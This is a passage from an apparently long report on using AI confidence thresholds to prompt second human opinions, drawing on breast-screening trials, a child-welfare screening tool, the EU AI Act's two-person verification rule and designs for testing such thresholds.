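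The disagreement trigger works worst when users make the same errors as the AI. Suppose users are right on only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Disagreement would then send only 60 of the AI's 150 errors to a peer, while low confidence would still send 120. A peer with the same blind spots as the user would correct few of the errors that the user shares with the AI, so the extra consultations help only if the peer has different expertise or information. Neither trigger would catch the 18 errors that the AI makes with confidence and the user shares, so only the random checks of unflagged cases described earlier would find them.

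A confidence threshold sends the same cases to peers whoever the user is, whereas disagreement generally produces more consultations for less accurate users, who may need them more. In the colonoscopy data in *Beyond AI advice*, tie-breaks were necessary in 25% of cases for non-experts and 20% for experts. A hospital can change the number of low-confidence prompts by moving the thresholds, but it has less control over the number of disagreements, which depends mainly on how often its staff and the AI err.

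Using disagreement as the trigger requires users to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI saves them no time. Otherwise, a user might go along with wrong advice and no disagreement would appear. Even users who are free to disagree may look less closely, as Agarwal and colleagues found when people saw confident predictions. Software can enforce the order by hiding the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, judging first did not protect people from wrong advice, but they could revise their answers after seeing it. The tree uses the first answer without revision.

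A low-confidence trigger can work without users first making their own judgment, which makes it more practical when they rely on the AI to save time. A compromise is to ask users for an unaided answer only when the AI's confidence is low enough to fall in the referral zone. The system can then require both low confidence and disagreement for a referral, but it cannot detect errors the AI makes with high confidence.

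### Moving the thresholds after the user's first answer

A hospital can treat the two triggers as one rule. The threshold formulas use the probability that action is right given everything known before the consultation, including the user's unaided answer. If users are right on 70% of cases that need action and 70% of those that don't, a yes from the user multiplies the odds that action is right by 7/3, and a no divides them by 7/3.

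In the earlier worked example with a peer who is right 90% of the time, a miss carried a loss of 10, a false positive 5 and a consultation 0.5. Adjusting the thresholds for the user's first answer turns the single referral zone into two:

| User's first answer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Act | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Do not act | 0.22 | 0.86 |

At an output of 0.60, the output alone would prompt the user to consult a peer, but a user who wants to act no longer needs to. At 0.80, a user who does not want to act gets a prompt, even though the output alone would not have triggered one. At 0.40, the prompt appears whatever the user's answer, because a highly accurate peer could still change the decision. At 0.95, no prompt appears even if the user disagrees, because the AI's evidence outweighs anything the user and the peer could say against it.

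The calculation assumes that the user and the AI err independently. If they often make the same mistakes, the user's agreement adds less evidence and the zones should move less. A hospital can avoid this assumption by using the multicalibration described earlier to count how often action was right for each combination of the user's unaided answer and the AI's output. This requires more data than setting a single pair of thresholds. A hospital that accepts disagreement as a trigger for referral would still require a second physician for confident disagreements that fall outside these zones.

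## What has happened where a score decides who gets a second human opinion?

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, so every woman gets a second opinion without any threshold. Because radiologists are scarce, researchers have tested whether an AI score can pick out the mammograms that still need two readers. Their studies cover hundreds of thousands of women and real medical decisions. The scores measure suspicion of cancer rather than uncertainty, so a high score is a reason to act.

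### One radiologist or two

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

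The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, and both could see the AI's score. For scores of 8 or more, the program could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists switched these marks on after reading the image without them. In both groups, radiologists could take a hard case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

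The first 39,996 women screened with AI show how sharply the score separated them:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The program gave no score for the other 306. Suppose a second radiologist would find one further cancer for every ten in the table. The case for the chosen threshold is that finding one extra cancer would then take about 140 second readings at a score of 10, compared with about 2,100 at 8 or 9 and about 51,000 at 1 to 7.

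The table counts only the cancers that radiologists found. It leaves out interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. In earlier studies of the same software, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so more than half would have had a single reader under the MASAI rule. A second reader could not have caught them all, because many interval cancers show no clear sign on the earlier image.

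MASAI used one threshold, but a full referral zone would also have an upper one, above which a woman is recalled without a second reading. The trial came close to this by flagging scores above 9.8. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 490 women with this flag, radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added about 300 recalls to a total of 861, so human judgment was still useful for the highest scores.

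### Results, including cancers between screenings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what radiologists found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the figures on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity.

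| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

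The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a 20% increase, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11, from about 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them earlier may make treatment easier, and 53 of the 76 were invasive. But some may never have caused harm, and finding those also raises sensitivity.

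### What the MASAI threshold explains

Random assignment makes the trial a fair comparison of two whole procedures, but the AI-supported procedure changed several things at once. The threshold removed the second reader from about 92% of examinations, which explains the 44% drop in readings. It never added a reader, because everyone in the control group already had two. Removing readers is unlikely to have helped find more cancers, so the extra cancers were probably found because of the scores and marks radiologists saw on screen.

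The trial also can't show how much the second radiologist contributed at a score of 10. The first radiologist might have found nearly all of the 208 cancers with only the AI's help. Measuring the second radiologist's contribution would require giving everyone the same AI support and randomly varying only the number of radiologists.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. They were deliberately using the kind of reassurance that can be dangerous when a system gives no prompt. The interval cancer rate suggests that this reassurance did no serious harm overall. But the overall rate might not show an increase in missed cancers among women with low scores if a decrease among women with high scores offset it.

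The researchers had worried that radiologists anxious about reading alone would send more examinations to consensus meetings, but the rate was 3.8% in the AI group and 3.7% in the control group. A hospital that withdraws routine second opinions below a threshold could still let staff request them with little extra work. However, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and less experienced users might ask more often or fail to notice that they should.

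Which examinations reach the threshold depends on the software. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed. A clinic that updates the software but keeps the threshold at 10 may therefore refer different examinations, so it needs ongoing monitoring like that developed at Stanford for brain scans.

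### A score that calls a meeting

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an AI score above a preset level sent the examination to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. The radiologists at the conference could see the AI's findings.

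This is closer to a referral than MASAI was, because the score led people to discuss cases that would otherwise have been given the all-clear. But the conference made the decision rather than the user, and the discussion was triggered by strong suspicion, not doubt.

The researchers compared different combinations of readers on the same women, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. This figure combines the loss of a radiologist with the gain from the AI's flags and the meetings that followed. Two radiologists plus the AI also did better than conventional reading, and that comparison is more informative about the effect of adding a score-triggered meeting to existing practice.

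*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools the detection rates from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises against using the pooled figure, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. In MASAI, the score was used to decide which mammograms needed one fewer reader, while in ScreenTrustCAD it was used to decide which ones to discuss at a meeting. An average of the two would not estimate the effect of any threshold that a hospital could adopt.

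### Simulated decision referral

German researchers developed the "decision-referral" design mentioned earlier, a form of deferral with two thresholds. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated it on past mammograms. A score below the lower threshold counted as normal, and a score above the upper one counted as suspicious. For scores in between, the original radiologist's judgment stood.

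The researchers set the lower threshold so that a target share of cancers would score above it, and the upper threshold so that a target share of healthy women would score below it. They tried 16 pairs of thresholds. The table shows three of them, tested on 82,851 examinations from two sites whose data had not been used to develop the AI.

| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Examinations correctly cleared by the AI |
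|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall, yet combining the two with thresholds at 97% and 98% did better than either alone. This works because the AI was better than the radiologist on the cases where its score was extreme. Among the pairs of thresholds in the table, those that let the AI clear fewer images and raise more alarms find more cancers but also send more healthy women for further checks.

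The simulated radiologists accepted every confident AI classification, right or wrong. The simulation counted only cancers that two radiologists and their consensus process had originally found, so it could not show whether the AI would detect cancers they had missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, paid for the study. The results are useful for choosing thresholds but are little evidence of how people respond to the messages.

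### An alert to look again

The PRAIM study used this approach at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, they and a head radiologist discussed it at a consensus conference.

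Radiologists who used the AI software could see two kinds of message. The software tagged examinations that scored below the lower threshold as "normal". For those above the upper threshold, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The researchers had used past data to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. The radiologist saw no AI message for scores between the thresholds, whereas a referral zone prompts the user at those middle scores.

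When the AI is highly confident and disagrees with a radiologist who has just cleared an image, the safety net prompts that same radiologist to look again, now knowing what the AI found. The radiologist may defend the original answer or give in to the software, whereas a colleague would bring a fresh judgment. The alert brings in a peer only if the radiologist accepts it, which sends the case to the consensus conference.

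| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The score was above the upper threshold | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had cleared the image and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one useful alert in 109 in the earlier example of alert fatigue. Radiologists still rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, whereas the simulation assumed they would accept all of them. The consensus process then screened out half of the cases in which the radiologist had accepted the alert.

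Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them independently. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, but the researchers plan to find out from later diagnoses. A programme could send the rejected alerts to another radiologist, which would add between four and five readings per 1,000 women.

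The "normal" tag could falsely reassure radiologists. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those without a message and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. The tag may have made them hurry, or the tagged images may have been easier to read, and the study has no reading times from the control group to settle this. Radiologists were still checking tagged examinations for cancer, since they found 20 cancers among the 154,891.

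### How far to trust the PRAIM comparison

The researchers did not randomly assign women or radiologists to the AI. Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged cases with the AI software and switched to other software for the rest. This left the control group with more than its share of suspicious images, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

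They corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, judging by the radiologists involved and whether the AI had tagged the image as normal. The correction changed the picture considerably:

| | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
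| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group had 8% more cancers found and 16% more recalls. The correction raised the increase in cancers found to 17.6% and turned the increase in recalls into a 2.5% decrease, which was not significant.

In one of several checks, the researchers applied the method to a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and it gave a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. The safety-net count separately supports the gain in detection, because its 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the corrected difference of 1.0.

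More than half of that difference came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a significant increase. If much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis, the upper threshold may be too low for the benefit it brings. Data on interval cancers and later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

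Even a perfect correction would not isolate the effect of either threshold, because every radiologist with the AI software could get both kinds of message. The safety-net count does link particular cancers to the upper threshold, but there is no similar count for the lower one, because a radiologist who correctly clears a tagged image might have cleared it without the tag.

### An investigation unless a supervisor objects

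Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses thresholds when its child-welfare staff decide which reports of possible neglect and other risks to children to investigate. Since 2016 the staff have had a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The score plays no part in reports of abuse, because state law requires an investigation of those.

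Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) sets out the rule as it stood in April 2024:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

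Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as part of this work.

The thresholds resemble those in PRAIM, with a clear message at high and low scores and human judgment in between. But supervisors can intervene at any score, so the score doesn't determine whether a second person joins the decision, only what happens if no supervisor intervenes. Staff need a supervisor's agreement to depart from the system's answer when the score is extreme, whereas a referral zone directs extra human attention to doubtful cases.

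Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed only 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018. During the tool's first year, a fault caused it to show some wrong scores. According to the county's 2024 review, staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones shown, so staff were evidently using other information.

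After an investigation begins, the investigator never sees the score, which protects their judgment from the AI's influence. They do know that someone thought the report worth pursuing. In the second reading in MASAI, by contrast, both radiologists knew the score.

Stanford researchers compared about 31,000 children in reports from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from after. According to the summary in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the chance of an investigation rose by only 2 percentage points overall, but it fell for low-risk children and rose substantially for high-risk ones, which is what the two defaults should produce.

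The effects on children are harder to attribute to the tool. The share of investigations that led the county to open a case for services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where staff did not use the tool. Other policy changes therefore probably explain most of the drop, rather than the tool prompting needless investigations. Removals from home within six months also fell, though the drop was smaller and not significant for abuse reports. The later period included other policy changes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the tool or isolate the effect of its cutoff at 18.

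A separate analysis that the county cites found that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. A default that applies to everyone above a threshold could narrow such a gap just by leaving less room for different treatment, so the change doesn't show that the right families were investigated. The score also predicts removal, a decision by the authorities that is only a proxy for harm.

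Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, where a referral zone would sit. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the context, and they rarely changed their decision. If users elsewhere behave the same way, a score in the referral zone will not prompt anyone to consult a colleague, and the system will have to suggest it explicitly.

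### Two people for every match

A law can also require a second person to check a result, whatever its score. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. One of them may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

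The Act originally set this requirement to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Organisations that use such systems can find the date in force in the Act's current consolidated text.

The system still uses a score to decide whether two images are similar enough to report as a match. The rule then treats every reported match the same, whether it barely passed or was near-perfect. It therefore also applies to errors made with high confidence, which a referral zone would miss. It doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because it covers only positive identifications.

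In a made-up example, a system reports 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong. Each human checker confirms 20% of wrong matches and rejects 5% of right ones, independently of other checkers. A second person looks only if the first confirms the match, and both must confirm it. With the threshold, only the 300 least confident matches, which include 60 of the wrong ones, need a second person.

| Rule | Second checks | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches rejected |
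|---|---|---|---|
| One person for every match | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Second person for low confidence | 240 | About 10 | About 56 |
| Two people for every match | 875 | 4 | About 88 |

The threshold prevents more than half of the wrong confirmations that the two-person rule prevents, with little more than a quarter of the second checks. The two-person rule makes sense if a wrong match could lead to an arrest and the remaining six errors are too many. It also rejects more correct matches than the alternatives, because either person can block a match. The balance would be different in breast screening, where requiring two radiologists to agree before recalling a woman would miss more cancers.

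Checking separately also matters. If the second person knew the first one's answer and repeated it half the time, the two-person rule would let through 12 wrong matches instead of four. That is slightly more than the threshold lets through with independent checkers, and the two-person rule would still need more than three times as many second checks.

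## How can a threshold's effect on decisions and accuracy be tested?

A hospital can test a threshold's effect more directly than MASAI and PRAIM, which could not isolate it. It can start by analysing its own records, which costs little, then run experiments once it has two thresholds worth comparing.

### Replaying thresholds on past cases

In a replay, an analyst applies a pair of thresholds to old cases with known answers, as researchers did with the eye program. If the records also contain a second person's judgment on those cases, the analyst can estimate how much that judgment would have improved accuracy.

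Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, work out what a replay measures when a human's answer replaces the AI's. The overall gain in accuracy is

overall gain = share of cases deferred × average gain on those cases.

In the chest X-ray data, deferring a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on those cases by 21 percentage points, so the overall gain was about 4 points. Both figures are useful because a small overall gain can hide a large one on the cases people discuss. Replays can also reveal unequal effects. The gain on deferred cases was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. On photographs of galaxies, where the AI was better than the people, deferring a large share of cases lowered accuracy.

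A replay assumes that people would have given the same answers if the threshold had been in place. Most evaluations of deferral make this assumption, but it did not hold when Jabbour and colleagues tested it. Clinicians in their study missed more treatments after a deferral message than without AI. Replaying referrals also requires assuming how often users would consult the peer and follow the answer. Replays can therefore rule out thresholds that pick the wrong cases, but they can't show that a threshold improves decisions.

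### Simulating users

A simulation uses explicit guesses about how people will behave, instead of assuming they behave as before. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) simulated yes-or-no decisions, using 42 parameters for each scenario. Their main example is radiologists looking for cancer.

They start by separating the decisions that the AI changes for the better from those it changes for the worse. In one set of made-up figures, the AI changes 19.5% of all decisions:

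| | Right only because of the AI | Wrong only because of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer | 2.5% | 1% |
| Patient does not have cancer | 9% | 7% |

Accuracy rises by 3.5 points, the net result of 11.5 points of helpful changes and 8 points of harmful ones. The distinction matters to a hospital because people notice the two kinds of change at different rates. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers would discover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it. With the values they assign to each outcome, the AI raises the average benefit per case from 0.18 to 0.40. Subtracting a penalty for blame over the discovered errors lowers the hospital's benefit to 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 it had without the AI.

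They then compare policies for when to accept the AI's answer. In symmetric triage, the clinician accepts every confident answer, positive or negative, which covers about 65% of cases, and decides the rest alone. In asymmetric triage, the clinician accepts only confident positive answers. The figures below are for a scenario in which the AI and the clinician tend to make different errors.

| Policy | Benefit from better decisions, compared with no AI | Benefit to the hospital after blame |
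|---|---|---|
| Accept every AI answer | About 0.04 | Negative |
| Symmetric triage | 0.078 | Negative |
| Asymmetric triage | 0.066 | Positive |

Asymmetric triage slightly reduces accuracy but avoids nearly all the missed cancers for which people would blame the AI. The equivalent in a referral design is to remove the lower threshold, so that no case is cleared without a prompt to consult a peer. That would take far more of the peers' time, which these results do not include.

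The results depend on the chosen values, and the simulation does not include a human peer. A version that models referral would need at least the chance that a user responds to a prompt, the chance that the peer is right when the AI is wrong, and the chance that the user follows the peer's advice. It would mainly help researchers decide what to measure first, by showing which of these chances affects the result most.

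### Experiments with prepared cases

Researchers can measure such behaviour by giving professionals written cases (vignettes) or medical images with known answers. This poses no risk to patients, and researchers can include as many borderline cases as they need.

Jabbour and colleagues drew on 45 real patients and made sure that half the cases each clinician saw with AI contained at least one potentially harmful prediction. The unaided cases always came first. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a simple way to avoid this fixed order. Clinicians reviewed four vignettes and received AI advice on all but one, which the researchers picked at random, so the unaided case could come at any point. However, a clinician who has just used the AI on other patients may decide the unaided case differently from someone who has never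 used it.

The number of cases matters as well as the number of people. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians, but the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' unaided accuracy still ran from 47% to 75%. A likely reason is that the cases varied a lot in difficulty, which recruiting more clinicians would not change. The study's statistical model accounted for differences between patients, diagnoses and clinicians, and a study of referral should do the same.

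A vignette study of referral could connect users with real colleagues or show them opinions that colleagues had recorded earlier. Recorded opinions are cheaper and guarantee that the colleague has not seen the AI's advice, but users can't question them. Asking for help in either version is easier than interrupting a busy colleague on a ward, so the study would probably overestimate how often users consult colleagues. It can still show what users do with an opinion once they have it.

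### A trial with four arms

To find out whether a threshold improves real decisions, researchers can randomly assign users to four arms:

- **Advice alone:** users see the AI's advice and never receive a prompt.
- **Threshold prompts:** users see the advice, with a prompt to consult a peer when the output is in the referral zone.
- **Random prompts:** users see the advice and receive the same number of prompts, but on randomly chosen cases.
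- **Peer on every case:** users see the advice and always consult a peer.

The hospital from earlier examples can illustrate these comparisons. Its AI is right on 95% of the 600 cases outside the zone and 70% of the 400 inside it. Suppose users follow the AI unless they consult a peer, and they consult one whenever prompted. Suppose also that consultation corrects half of the AI's errors but leads users to abandon 5% of its right answers.

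| Arm | Consultations | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0 | 850 |
| Threshold prompts | 400 | 896 |
| Random prompts | 400 | 863 |
| Peer on every case | 1,000 | About 883 |

Threshold prompts lead to 46 more right decisions than advice alone. A trial with only those two arms could not separate the 13 that random prompts would also have produced from the 33 that come from choosing the right cases. Consulting a peer on every case leads to fewer right decisions than using the threshold, because outside the zone peers overturn more right answers than wrong ones. With better peers, consulting on every case would lead to more right decisions than the threshold, and the difference would be the accuracy the hospital gives up to save 600 consultations.

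If both arms use a neutral message, such as "Please discuss this case with a colleague", the comparison measures the effect of which cases trigger a prompt. A message that the AI is unsure would be false for many cases in the random arm, and users there would soon stop believing it. Even with neutral wording, users may work out that random prompts are uninformative and ignore more of them, so researchers should report how often users in each arm consulted a colleague.

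Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, used the same idea to study an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group always received advice, while the other received none on randomly chosen decisions, so abstaining did not improve the quality of the advice. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and it tended to make others less willing. Selective advice can therefore change behaviour even when the selection is random. Because opposite effects could cancel out in an average, a trial of prompts to consult other people should ask participants to rate their own expertise before it begins.

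*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) studied meaningful selection in a large experiment. People made better decisions when an algorithm gave advice only where it was likely to help than when it gave advice on a fixed basis. The four-arm trial would separate these two influences for prompts to consult other people.

The four arms cannot separate the effect of consulting someone from the effect of the prompt itself, because a prompt can make users think harder even if they talk to nobody. A fifth arm could show users a message at the same threshold asking them to recheck the case themselves. The main analysis should compare everyone in one arm with everyone in another, because users who respond to a prompt may differ from those who ignore it in experience or in how hard they found the case.

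### Randomising cases, users or departments

A trial could randomise each case instead of each user, so that the same doctor gets threshold prompts for some patients and not for others. This design needs fewer doctors, but what happens in one case can affect how the doctor decides the next.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways in which this can happen:

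- People who see a score on only some cases may ignore it in order to treat all cases consistently.
- They may respond less as the share of cases flagged as high-risk grows, because they have limited time.
- They may lose trust as they see more errors.

The examples concern judges and risk scores, but the point about limited time also applies to referral, so a trial of one pair of thresholds doesn't show how users would respond to another.

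Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They calculate how far a trial that randomises by case can go wrong. In one model, users gradually become more willing to follow the algorithm. After many decisions, the estimated gain in accuracy is too low by

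(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b*,

where *p* is the share of cases with assistance, *a* is the algorithm's accuracy and *b* is how much long exposure raises the chance of following it. If half the cases have assistance, the algorithm is right 85% of the time and *b* is 10 percentage points, the estimate is 3.5 points too low. The trial gives users only half the exposure they would have in ordinary use, so it captures only half of the change in their behaviour.

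Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. In a trial that randomises by case, users see fewer prompts than they would in full use, so they tire of them less and the benefit looks too large.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some users always have assistance, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. This separates three effects:

- The immediate effect is what happens when a user first gets assistance.
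- The habituation effect is how that changes with repeated use. Added to the immediate effect, it gives the total effect.
- The skilling effect is how users perform after losing assistance, compared with people who never had it.

For referral, measuring the skilling effect would show whether users who rely on prompts forget to ask for help on their own. However, the design needs many users. In simulations where long exposure raised the chance of following the algorithm by 10 percentage points, it estimated the total effect more accurately than randomising by case did, but only when there were more than about 830 users. In a smaller trial, assigning each user to one arm throughout is simpler. Having every user work under all conditions in random order, as in the loan experiment with coarsened scores, is efficient, but users may carry habits from one condition to the next.

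Another difficulty with referral is that the arms may share peers. If users in one arm consult a colleague on every case, users in the threshold arm will wait longer for an answer. Peers may also be users themselves and talk about the prompts they have seen. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or clusters when users compete for limited resources or influence each other. A hospital could instead give each arm its own peers, but it would have to check that the groups of peers were equally good.

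### What to measure

In every arm, the software should record whether each case falls in the referral zone, even if the user never sees a prompt. Researchers can then compare the same kinds of cases across arms.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy inside and outside the zone | Share of final decisions that are right in each group |
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong AI advice that users follow |
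| Under-reliance | Share of right AI advice that users reject |
| Response to prompts | Share of prompts that lead to a consultation |
| Changed decisions | Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong |
| Time | Minutes from opening the case to the final decision, including any wait |
| Peer workload | Number and length of consultations, and delays to the peers' own work |

Accuracy outside the zone is the test for false reassurance, which would make it lower with threshold prompts than with advice alone.

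Changed decisions are hard to measure because, as Lehner and Yeo point out, clinicians who have seen an AI's answer can't forget it and decide the case again without it. The effect of a prompt to consult someone is easier to measure, because the prompt can come after the advice. The software can record a provisional decision once the user has seen the advice, show the prompt, and then record the final decision. But people may stick to an answer once they have entered it, so researchers should either ask for provisional decisions in every arm or use them only in a separate small study. Without provisional decisions, comparing the arms shows only the net change.

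### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 79%. They want an 80% chance of finding it (the power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every decision is independent, the number needed in each arm is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. This gives 7.85 × 0.353/0.0016, or about 1,730 decisions per arm.

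Decisions by the same user are not independent, because some users are better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than decisions by different people to 1 for identical. When researchers randomise by user, they have to multiply the number of decisions by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases per user and ρ is the correlation. With 40 cases per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so each arm needs about 5,100 decisions from 128 users. A trial with four arms would need 512 users. Giving each user more cases helps less than recruiting more users. With 80 cases each, the trial would need about 8,600 decisions per arm and still 107 users.

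A 4-point gain may also be too much to expect. If the system refers a fifth of cases, accuracy on those rises by 10 points, and accuracy on the rest stays the same, the overall gain is 2 points. Detecting a rise from 75% to 77% takes about 7,150 independent decisions per arm, or 21,000 if each user decides 40 cases. If the test counts only cases inside the zone, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent decisions per arm, or 1,040 if 26 users each decide 40 such cases.

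Researchers should therefore include extra cases from the zone. If half the trial cases come from the zone instead of the usual fifth, researchers can still estimate the overall effect by weighting the result inside the zone by 0.2 and the result outside it by 0.8. However, users would then see prompts on half their cases and might tire of them sooner than in ordinary use. A shorter trial period at the normal rate of prompts would show whether this happens.

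The trial also needs enough cases outside the zone, because a loss of 1 point there would cancel 0.8 of the 2-point gain. Researchers can look for such a loss efficiently by including more of the AI's confident errors. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of these errors that users catch takes about 350 of them per arm, before allowing for similarity among each user's responses. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases outside the zone, an ordinary sample would need about 7,000 such cases to contain that many errors. The added errors will make the AI look less reliable than it is, which could make users more alert, so researchers should spread them thinly.

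### Comparing cases on either side of a live threshold

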